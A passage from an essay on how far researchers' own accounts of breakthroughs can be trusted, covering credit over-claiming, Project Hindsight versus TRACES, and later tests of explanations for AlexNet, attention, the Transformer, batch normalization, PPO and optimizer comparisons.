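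The excess is larger among co-authors. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman sent questionnaires to the 484 researchers who wrote 145 articles on organisational behaviour. Those who considered only their own part claimed shares that added up to about 140% per article. In *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), Schroeder, Caruso and Epley used the same data to test the effect of team size, and put the total at 205% for articles with three authors and 261% for those with six. However, fewer than half of the first authors and only a tenth of the fourth authors had replied. The calculation used imputed values for first authors' claims, so the rise with team size is more believable than the totals.

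The same researchers then tried a task with countable output. They randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six, and each person squeezed a handgrip as often as possible in a minute. The shares of the work that members claimed added up to 104% in the small teams and 114% in the large ones. Team size therefore still has an effect, but a much smaller one when, unlike in research, everybody can see the work and it is all of the same kind.

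*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) has the largest collection of researchers' claims about their share of the work on a paper, with 46,910 taken from applications for Canadian research scholarships. On papers with three authors, first authors claimed 77% of the work on average, second authors 41% and third authors 37%, for a total of 155%. Applicants had a strong incentive to look good, and the three averages come from different people on different papers. If scholarship applicants tend to do more work than their co-authors, part of the excess over 100% isn't exaggeration.

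Forecasters risk counting the same contribution twice. If three inventors each recall that their own idea was decisive, the project will seem to have had three decisive ideas. It helps to ask each inventor first what the others did, which reduced over-claiming in the surveys and in the handgrip contest. None of these studies measured how much credit people give to equipment. But if people overlook what they didn't see, a researcher will probably remember the reasoning behind an experiment better than the work of those who kept the computers running.

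### Reports made during the work

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended the use of people's reports about their own thinking, provided the reports are made at the time. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, but something else may displace it within a few seconds. People questioned the next day have to search long-term memory, and they fill the gaps by inference.

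What people say while they work closely matches what they do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card somewhere other than where they had just said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. Thinking aloud also makes insights look less sudden. In a 1937 study, people solving block puzzles sometimes said the answer had come from nowhere, but their earlier remarks always contained the steps that led to it. Even in Maier's experiment, everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step also remembered the hint. Those who didn't mention the hint described the idea as coming to them all at once.

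Ericsson and Simon also thought that many of the questions in the earlier studies were unanswerable. No shopper could remember choosing the right-hand stockings because of their position, since the effect shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. People also have no memory to draw on when asked what they would have done in other circumstances. A programmer who has to say how long a task would have taken without AI has the same problem.

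Reports made at the time also have gaps. People fall silent when the work gets hard, and they have little to report when using a practised skill. They also censor their ideas more in a written log than when speaking aloud. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that such a record is reliable "only for what it positively contains".

This is a reason to trust logs more than memoirs. The most useful log entries are predictions written before a run, such as "a lower learning rate should fix this" (the learning rate is how far training moves the parameters at each step). Their writers, like the students who hadn't heard how the war ended, don't yet know the outcome. An explanation written the next morning, after seeing the results, is already hindsight. Memoirs are better on particulars than on causes. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know many facts about their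 own past. An inventor may well be right about which experiment came first and who was in the room, but wrong about why it occurred to anyone to try it.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

An investigator can also start from a finished product and trace its origins through documents and interviews with many people. In the 1960s, two US government agencies sponsored large studies of this kind, which reached nearly opposite results.

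The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its spending on research since the Second World War had been worthwhile. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, with older equipment. They looked for "events", pieces of research or development that had helped make the newer system better. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who published the main results in *Science* in 1967, classed 91% of some 700 events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected research, done without a practical need in mind, accounted for 0.3%, or two events.

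This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which pays for undirected research. It commissioned the IIT Research Institute in Chicago to produce the study TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968).

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations, including the video recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill |
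| Period covered | About 20 years | About 50 years, sometimes more |
| Events | About 700 | About 340 |
| Undirected research | 0.3% | 70% |

Each sponsor got the answer that suited it. The choice of cases probably helped, since an electron microscope depends more obviously on physics than a transport aircraft does. The investigators also asked different questions. In Project Hindsight, an event counted if it helped explain why a system was better than its predecessor. Classical mechanics could not explain why a new aircraft was better than an old one, because both depended on it. In TRACES, the investigators asked what the innovation had needed to exist at all.

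The difference in period may matter most. Undirected research in TRACES was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, which was mostly too early for Project Hindsight to include. Sherwin and Isenson knew this and wrote that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline percentages do, but people quoted the percentages when they argued about budgets.

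### How the time window changes the answer

Suppose investigators trace an invention back through 100 events and agree about what each one was. They call an event an "idea" if it came from trying to understand something, and "engineering" if it came from trying to make something work. The numbers are hypothetical, but they follow the pattern in TRACES, with ideas concentrated in the earlier years.

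| Years before the invention | Ideas | Engineering | Share of ideas if the study stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1 | 19 | 1 of 20 = 5% |
| 11–20 | 3 | 17 | 4 of 40 = 10% |
| 21–30 | 14 | 6 | 18 of 60 = 30% |
| 31–50 | 32 | 8 | 50 of 100 = 50% |

Every row uses the same history, but the share credited to ideas is ten times as large with a 50-year window as with a 10-year one. The share also depends on how events are counted. Grouping the 19 engineering events of the last decade into five large projects would raise the share of ideas in that decade from one event in twenty to one in six. Both official studies counted each event equally, so a new theory could count as much as a better glue.

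The right window depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A short window is more useful for forecasting what AI agents could add to language models in the next three years, because the agents can already read about the older ideas. A forecaster needs a long window to judge whether progress could continue for thirty years without new ideas. The same choice is implicit in informal histories. Karpathy looked back 23 years, so he could say that the network of 2012 would have looked familiar in 1989. An accurate history of AlexNet that begins in 2007 will be largely about chips and labelled images.

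However long the window, these studies start from successes, as memoirs do, so they can't show what fraction of ideas led to anything.

### Ten advances in medicine

Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, sought stronger evidence for the argument about basic research. For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they had physicians vote for the most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart and lungs, and studied the top ten. One was open-heart surgery. Surgeons had used general anaesthesia since 1846, but the first successful operation with a heart-lung machine came in 1953, and Comroe and Dripps asked what people had needed to learn in between. With the help of consultants, they picked out 529 key articles on which the ten advances depended. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research, and found that 41% reported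 work that had no clinical purpose when it was done.

The second figure is higher because they called a study "basic" if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if it was a study of a disease in patients. Under Project Hindsight's definition, much of this would have been research directed at a need.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *Basic research and health*, tried to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They instead followed references back from recent clinical papers and sorted the earlier papers by the kind of journal that published them. By this measure, only 2% to 21% of the research behind the advances was basic.

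That is far below 62%, but the difference doesn't show that Comroe and Dripps had the history wrong. A study of how a baby's lungs fail, published in a paediatrics journal, is basic research by the older definition and clinical research by the newer one. Following references also introduces a bias, because scientists stop citing a discovery once it has become one of Latour and Woolgar's type 5 statements. The search will therefore tend to miss the oldest and most widely used ideas.

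## First-hand histories of famous breakthroughs

Most of the people behind the main advances in machine learning are still alive, have told their stories in public, and have published papers with exact dates, so their accounts are easier to check than most.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, programs got five guesses at what each photograph showed. According to the organisers' results slides, the best entry failed 28% of the time in 2010, 26% in 2011 and 16% in 2012, when AlexNet won. Nobody disputes these numbers, but explanations of the 2012 drop depend on who gives them and when.

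Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the AlexNet project at the University of Toronto, described it to Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field. He credits Ilya Sutskever with seeing that a neural network would win, and Alex Krizhevsky with writing better GPU code than anyone else. Hinton says he bought the GPUs and added a few ideas, but "didn't really want to work on it". Hsu (2025) gives much the same account in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum, but Hinton reviewed the text, so it is hardly independent evidence. Hsu adds that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it.

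The paper describes the settings that worked and says little about that year, but the two versions of its abstract show a trace of it. The abstract on the conference website (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*) gives an error rate of 18.9% for a network of 500,000 neurons. The 2017 reprint gives 17.0% and 650,000. Apparently the team kept improving the network after writing the first abstract.

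The team also ranked the network's unusual features by importance. They put the ReLU first, a simpler formula for the output of each artificial neuron, because it made a small test network train six times as fast. Splitting the network across two GPUs came second, since it made room for a larger network and cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. The other two features cut the error by 1.2 and 0.3 points. These reductions are small compared with the 8.7 points by which AlexNet beat the best earlier result on the same photographs. Ablation results can't strictly be added together, and the team gave no comparable figure for the ReLU or for dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Even so, much of the gain probably came from the size of the network and the dataset. Part of the winning margin in the contest also came from combining seven networks, two of which had trained on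 a larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and the seven together had 15.3%.

In 2012 the team already expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results. By 2017 data and compute had become the main part of their account. In a new prologue to the reprint, they explain that earlier deep networks had failed for lack of both, and in the epilogue they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The two accounts are consistent, but the emphasis shifted as larger networks kept winning over those five years.

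Jürgen Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) gives a rival account. DanNet, a similar network from his laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012. He thinks fast GPU code was all that really mattered at the time, and that ReLUs and dropout helped but weren't necessary. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the credit, but the contests' dates and winners are on record. Hsu confirms the four wins, although he puts them all in 2011, and says they didn't change the field because the datasets were small. According to Hinton, Yann LeCun also realised that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest, but his students and postdocs declined to try. So at least three groups had the method. The witnesses can say who entered the contest first, but they can only guess how long the others would have taken.

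Participants also saw little of what happened elsewhere. A history told only from Toronto would leave out the origins of ImageNet and of CUDA, the software that opened GPUs to general computing. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) recounts that when Li arrived at Princeton in 2007, she got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who worked on WordNet, the database of words from which Li took ImageNet's categories. According to Understanding AI, neither Li nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking about neural networks when they started ImageNet and CUDA.

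### Attention

In early 2014, neural translation systems read a sentence with one network, squeezed it into a single list of numbers, and had a second network write the translation from that list. Long sentences lost detail on the way. *Attention* lets the second network look back at the source at every step. If h₁, h₂ and so on are lists of numbers that represent the source words in context, the network computes a weighted average

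c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and change with each word the network writes. A network translating from French will give most of the weight to "chat" when it is about to write "cat".

Dzmitry Bahdanau came up with the attention mechanism as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, and described how in an email that Andrej Karpathy published in 2024. He recalled doubting from the start that one list of numbers could hold a sentence. His first design had two cursors, one moving through the source text and the other through the translation, but it was too hard to build in the five weeks left of his internship. A simpler version, in which the cursors moved in step, more or less worked. He then thought of letting the network learn where to look in the source text, partly because he remembered his eyes going back and forth during translation exercises at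 school. He says this version worked on the first try.

Readers can check some of Bahdanau's account. Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio posted their paper on 1 September 2014. They cited earlier work by Alex Graves, whose handwriting program used a similar weighted window that moved through a text in only one direction. Bahdanau says he may have read Graves's paper before he had the idea. Nobody can check the part about the school exercises, which may be no more reliable than the explanations Maier's volunteers gave.

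Bahdanau thinks attention was a nearly obvious idea that became practical once GPUs were fast enough. His view is more credible because it plays down his own achievement. But it is a claim about what other people would have done, which he knows no better than anyone else, and ideas tend to look obvious once they have worked.

### The Transformer

Three years later, eight researchers at Google designed the Transformer, which relies on attention and drops the word-by-word processing of earlier translation systems. A footnote to their 2017 paper lists who did what, which is rare. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed this change in design, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main components, and Niki Parmar worked on "countless model variants".

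The later interviews mostly agree with the footnote, and they also describe the role of chance and skill. Shazeer told Steven Levy of *Wired* in 2024 that he joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the idea in a corridor. He then wrote his own version of the code. Uszkoreit said that such mechanisms need a few experienced "magicians" before they show any promise. Llion Jones, who suggested the title *Attention Is All You Need*, recalled at an Nvidia conference that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get. To their surprise, it got better, especially without its convolutions, the layers that scan for local patterns. So the team started with the idea of replacing recurrence, but the title's stronger claim came from these ablations.

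These accounts variously stress an idea, skilled programming and many trials, but they are compatible because they describe different stages of the work. The idea was also partly about hardware. "Attention Is All You Need" explains that the team dropped word-by-word processing because it prevents a GPU from handling all the words of a training sentence at once. Nobody on the team could know whether another design would have done as well after the same months of tuning by the same people.

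### Chain-of-thought prompting

Language models often do better on harder questions if they write out intermediate steps first. In 2022 Jason Wei, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google called this *chain-of-thought prompting* and measured its effect. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%, but small models gained little or nothing.

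Users discovered that step-by-step prompts helped language models before Google measured the effect systematically. In the summer of 2020, people who played AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, posted exchanges on the message board 4chan in which a character did arithmetic better when told to go step by step. The players posted what amused them and kept no count of failures, so their posts prove that people knew the trick but can't establish how well it worked. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a paper on prompting that included the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps".

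In his lectures, Zhou starts the history in 2017, with DeepMind researchers who trained a network to write out its reasoning on maths problems. This gives earlier researchers credit, but a history built from published papers will tend to leave out the players. Goedecke notes in *We are in the "gentleman scientist" era of AI research* that much of what people learn about AI models' abilities still comes from users' informal experiments. The Google team may have had the idea independently, or they may have picked up a hint and forgotten it.

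### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The company credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. In a launch video, one researcher recalled realising that the model's own reasoning had become more useful than reasoning written by people. Another remembered an early version that began to question its own mistakes.

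These are employees' memories in an advertisement for a product whose method OpenAI kept secret. A post from July 2023 is better evidence. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs, wrote on joining OpenAI that giving such programs more time to compute each move had helped as much as making them enormously larger, and that he would look for a general version of the method. He wrote this 14 months before o1's release, so hindsight can't have shaped it. The post shows that one member of the team had a guiding idea, but not that o1 came from it, since others at OpenAI were already working on mathematical reasoning.

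The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Its researchers had mainly rewarded correct final answers. They disclosed more than most papers do by also reporting two approaches that had failed for them, grading each step and searching through a tree of possible steps. R1's training used GRPO, a method DeepSeek had introduced early in 2024, before o1 came out. In GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes attempts like those that beat the average more likely. Goedecke traces the ingredients of GRPO to 1992 and 2016, and argues that DeepSeek's discovery was that they work well on large language models.

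### How a field rewrote its past

Participants have had only a few years to reshape these stories, but the history of the perceptron is much older. Frank Rosenblatt introduced this neural network in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such devices can't do some simple tasks. The standard example is firing only when exactly one of two inputs is on. To fire for each input alone, the perceptron needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. To not fire when both inputs are off, it needs t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it also fires when both are on.

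In the version that most AI researchers learned, this proof ended research on neural networks for more than a decade. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran compared that version with documents and interviews with participants. Neural-network researchers knew about the limits before *Perceptrons* appeared, and knew that more layers would overcome them, but had no good way to train the extra layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, but they didn't prove it. Olazaran argues that people came to treat the book as a decisive refutation because doing so justified giving the money and posts to symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, researchers revised the story again and described the supposed fatal flaw as an obstacle that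 better training methods had removed.

The older version survives in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI based partly on 45 interviews, which describes neural networks as dead for decades after *Perceptrons* and hidden layers as the new ingredient that revived them. Olazaran's interviewees were also recalling events from decades earlier, and his argument about motives is harder to establish than his chronology. But the chronology is enough to show that a whole field can agree on the wrong cause.

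### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is the best-known short history of AI, and it attributes progress to compute. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress then stalls. Eventually a more general method does better because it can use far more computation. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computing power hardly changes during a typical project, although its price falls exponentially over a slightly longer period. He expects two kinds of method, search and learning, to keep benefiting from more computation.

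Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced features that people had designed by hand.

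Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than his account suggests. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, points out that Deep Blue judged positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess. He guesses that on 1997 hardware, a program that learned purely by playing itself, as the best ones did twenty years later, would have lost to Deep Blue. Nielsen also objects that Sutton's claim is about what works "ultimately", which could mean in five years or a hundred. In the speech example, Sutton seems to merge two events. He describes a government-sponsored competition in the 1970s, but Koch and Peterson, who interviewed some of the people involved, date the statistical method's surprise victory to 1987. In vision, the AlexNet paper justified convolution by the need for "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for missing data.

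Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks had no suitable chip for decades, until the video-game industry produced one. If Hooker is right, Sutton's history shows which methods suited the computers that people happened to build, and ideas that needed a different machine never got a fair test.

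Koch and Peterson add that people also had to choose how to measure success. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began awarding grants to whichever program scored highest on unseen data. Accuracy displaced other aims, such as learning from few examples or producing explanations, and this favoured methods that improve with more data and compute. Their analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 found rapid growth in work on deep learning from 2013, while work on other methods stagnated. The timing fits their argument, but would also fit if deep learning was simply better.

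None of these replies refutes Sutton's explanation of the gains. Over several decades, methods that could use more compute did overtake those that couldn't. But he says much less about how researchers discovered those methods. In his account of speech recognition, computation became cheap "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding such means is researchers' everyday work, and it is the part of the history that a forecaster of automated research needs to know about.

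### The missing failures

A researcher's conviction is not a reliable sign that an idea is good. Hinton stuck with neural networks through decades of doubt, but he told Mitchell that in the 1980s he was also sure the future belonged to Boltzmann machines, a different kind of network. He withdrew as an author of a major book on neural networks, almost on the eve of publication, because its main method was backpropagation, the training procedure that nearly every network now uses. "That was a mistake," he says. We know about it only because he was right about neural networks in general.

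Suppose 200 researchers each spend ten years on an unpopular idea, and 10 of the ideas work. The 10 researchers who succeed each write a memoir about persisting despite doubt. Someone who read only the memoirs would think all persistent researchers succeed, when only 5% do. Persistence is evidence that an idea will work only if it is more common among people whose ideas work than among people whose ideas fail, and the memoirs leave out the second group.

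Sutton's history also leaves out failures. It lists cases where general methods and more compute succeeded, but not the projects that used a lot of computation and got nothing. A fair count would have to start from a list of ideas drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, such as all the papers at one conference.

### Old ideas and simultaneous discoveries

Ideas that failed when they were new and worked decades later come close to a natural experiment, because the idea stayed roughly the same while compute and data grew. In the 1980s Hinton trained a tiny language model on 104 examples. He told Mitchell that today's models, which learn from trillions, rest on the same principle. He and his colleagues thought they had solved everything. He says they were right, except that they needed more data and compute, and they didn't realise at the time that this was the main problem.

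Such cases suggest that much of the gain came from scale, but the ideas usually changed too. Hinton lists better neurons, better ways to prevent overfitting and the Transformer among the later additions. The sample of cases is also biased, because historians look for the ancestors of successful methods, not for old ideas that people retried on modern hardware and dropped again.

If several groups find the same thing independently at about the same time, the absence of any one of them would probably have made little difference. The five breakthroughs all had close relatives:

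| Breakthrough | Closest relative | Gap | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | DanNet's first contest win | 17 months earlier | Largely, but on smaller datasets |
| Attention in translation, September 2014 | Graves's Neural Turing Machines | 7 weeks later | Yes, according to Bahdanau |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Facebook's translator built from convolutions | 5 weeks earlier | Probably, but a different design |
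| Chain-of-thought paper, January 2022 | A Google paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate steps | 2 months earlier | No, same company |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1 | 4 months later | Partly, since o1 had shown it was possible |

If the rest of the field would come up with an idea once every g months on average, losing its first inventor would delay it by about g months. A single gap is a poor estimate of g, and which work counts as the "closest relative" is judged in hindsight. Still, gaps of weeks or months are hard to reconcile with the view that these advances depended on one irreplaceable person. The groups read the same papers and bought the same chips, which explains much of the timing.

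Finding an idea is different from seeing what it is good for. Several people worked out backpropagation between 1970 and the mid-1980s, but it had little effect on AI until Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 that networks could use it to learn useful representations. DanNet had been winning contests for over a year when Hinton's team entered AlexNet for ImageNet, but theirs was the first deep network submitted there. Sutskever saw the value of combining a network and a dataset that others had created, and he talked Krizhevsky into trying it. Without that, the result might well have come a year or more later.

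## Explanations in research papers that were later tested

Dates and author lists can settle who had an idea first, but not why it worked. Researchers usually offer an explanation in the paper that announces a method, and others have tested some of these explanations.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) accused machine-learning researchers, themselves included, of presenting guesses as explanations, which later researchers then repeat as facts. They also complained that teams change many things at once without running ablations. Inventing several improvements makes such a team seem to have done extra work, when it did too little to find out which one mattered.

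Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the review process encourages both habits, because reviewers want technical novelty and better tuning doesn't look novel. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations, since equations tend to convince reviewers. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, still objects that gains are hard to attribute when several changes affect a score at once.

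A claimed gain can fail a later test in three ways. It may turn out not to be real when the comparison is fair. It may be real but have a different cause from the one given in the paper. Or it may be real in the original experiments but not carry over to other models, tasks or sizes. For a forecaster, a gain that wasn't real means there was less progress than the literature suggests, while a gain with another cause means the progress happened but came from a different kind of work.

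### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy in an award speech at the field's largest conference. Alchemists invented useful things, such as ways to make glass and treat metals, but believed false theories about why they worked. Rahimi's main example was batch normalization, a popular way to speed up training. He said everyone repeated the same explanation of why it worked, but nobody had defined the key term or shown that the explanation was true.

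Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He said the demand for theory had led most researchers to ignore neural networks for a decade, even though the networks worked.

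LeCun's list depends on which theory he pairs with each invention. He notes that radio came before information theory, but it came after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves. He also defends methods that nobody can explain yet, while Rahimi was complaining about an explanation that people accepted without evidence. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht wrote that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and that by rigour they mostly meant controlled experiments. They also corrected one of their own examples, in which a small change in how a computer rounds numbers ruined a training run. They had presented it as a sign of how fragile and mysterious the methods were, but a colleague traced the failure to a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 up to 1, causing divisions by zero.

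Rahimi and LeCun agree that researchers often find methods that work before they understand them. This fits Patel's view that experiments can drive progress without explanations.

### Batch normalization

A neural network learns in small steps, each based on a *mini-batch* of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added an operation between the layers. For each number x that a layer computes, the network finds the mean μ and standard deviation σ of x over the mini-batch and passes on

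y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are parameters that the network learns. With this change, a leading image-recognition network needed only a fourteenth as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained that when training changes the early layers of a network, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers constantly have to readjust. They called this *internal covariate shift* and argued that their method, batch normalization, speeds up training by reducing it. Lipton and Steinhardt object that Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, so nobody could test the claim as written.

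In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the missing test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained an image-recognition network without batch normalization, with it, and with batch normalization followed by random noise. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so later layers received less stable inputs than in the plain network. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network learned almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much faster than the plain one. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from learning at all.

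Because mean and spread might be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best adjustment to one layer changed when training updated the layers before it. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much internal covariate shift as those without it, or more.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. The old explanation was that it stabilises the inputs to each layer. The paper's measurements fit the new explanation, since other ways of rescaling the numbers, which don't stabilise the inputs, also made the error smoother and training faster. But the experiments never varied smoothness on its own, as they had the stability of the inputs, so they are better evidence against the old explanation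 than for the new one.

Nobody disputes that batch normalization speeds up training. In 2025 the conference ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award, and the award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes, Ioffe recalled that one of Google's image networks used to take a month to train. Batch normalization cut this to fifteen days, and the higher learning rates it allowed cut it to three. He also discussed later research for and against the explanations of why it works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the old explanation, that batch normalization solves the problem of internal covariate shift.

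A false explanation can still lead people to a good method, and this one may have. In initial experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy calculated the mean and spread outside the training step and found that the model "blows up", so they reached the final version partly by trial and error. They don't say whether they started from the idea of internal covariate shift or settled on it later.

### PPO and the details in the code

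In 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that companies later used to train chatbots. They designed it to improve on their earlier method, TRPO. Both methods limit how far one update can change a program's behaviour. TRPO enforces the limit directly, which takes a lot of computation. PPO instead looks at the ratio

ρ = new probability of an action / old probability

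and *clips* it to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that training has nothing to gain by pushing the ratio further. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and most researchers gave clipping the credit.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read OpenAI's code and found nine other changes that the paper had left out or barely mentioned. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, set the network's starting parameters differently and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. None of these extras depends on PPO, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination on three simulated robots, with these average rewards:

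| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On the Hopper task, PPO as OpenAI released it, with extra code-level optimizations, scored 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Adding those optimizations to TRPO raised its score by 423 points, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by 99 points without them and only 47 with them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the optimizations scored highest.

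There was also a theoretical reason to doubt that clipping keeps the probability ratios within its limit. At the start of each update the old and new probabilities are equal, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. The first step can therefore push ratios well past the limit, and in practice the largest ratios consistently exceeded it.

When Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping but kept the extra programming details, PPO did about as well as before on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper. On Walker2d it lost 13% of its reward, more than chance would explain, so clipping may matter for some tasks. They also searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and for PPO without clipping, but used OpenAI's standard set for ordinary PPO, which gave the other two methods an advantage. Even so, much of PPO's gain evidently came from these details, while a forecaster who read only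 the PPO paper would credit the gain to clipping.

### Tuning the old method as carefully as the new one

Before training a network, researchers choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. They have more reason to tune these carefully for their own method than for the older one they compare it with.

By 2017 researchers had proposed many replacements for the LSTM in language models, each with a better score than the last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used an automatic search to tune several popular designs equally thoroughly. After this tuning, the standard LSTM, which had hardly changed in twenty years, beat the newer models and set records on two benchmarks. Lipton and Steinhardt cite this as a case where papers credited new designs with gains that came from tuning.

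*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reports a similar, independent result. A plain LSTM with better training and regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) beat the best published models on the same two benchmarks, though only narrowly on one of them. A reinforcement-learning program had designed one of the beaten models for the task. That design had looked like progress only because nobody had tuned the plain LSTM well enough.

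The same problem reappeared with *optimizers*, the rules for updating a model's parameters after each mini-batch. Most language-model developers use one called AdamW, and inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested ten optimizers, tuning each one separately at several model sizes. They found that researchers had often compared new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied set-up, changing only AdamW's learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast, which equals the largest speed-up claimed for its rivals.

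The best new optimizers, including Muon, kept some of their advantage. They were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Commercial models are far larger, so the advantage might disappear for them. However, the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, so at least one developer thought it was worth using at that size.

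### Transformer modifications

Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the Transformer, but developers have adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented dozens of them in the same 223-million-parameter model and tested them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference or made the model worse. Most of those that helped were small changes, made the model slower or larger, or had been developed in the same codebase that the study used.

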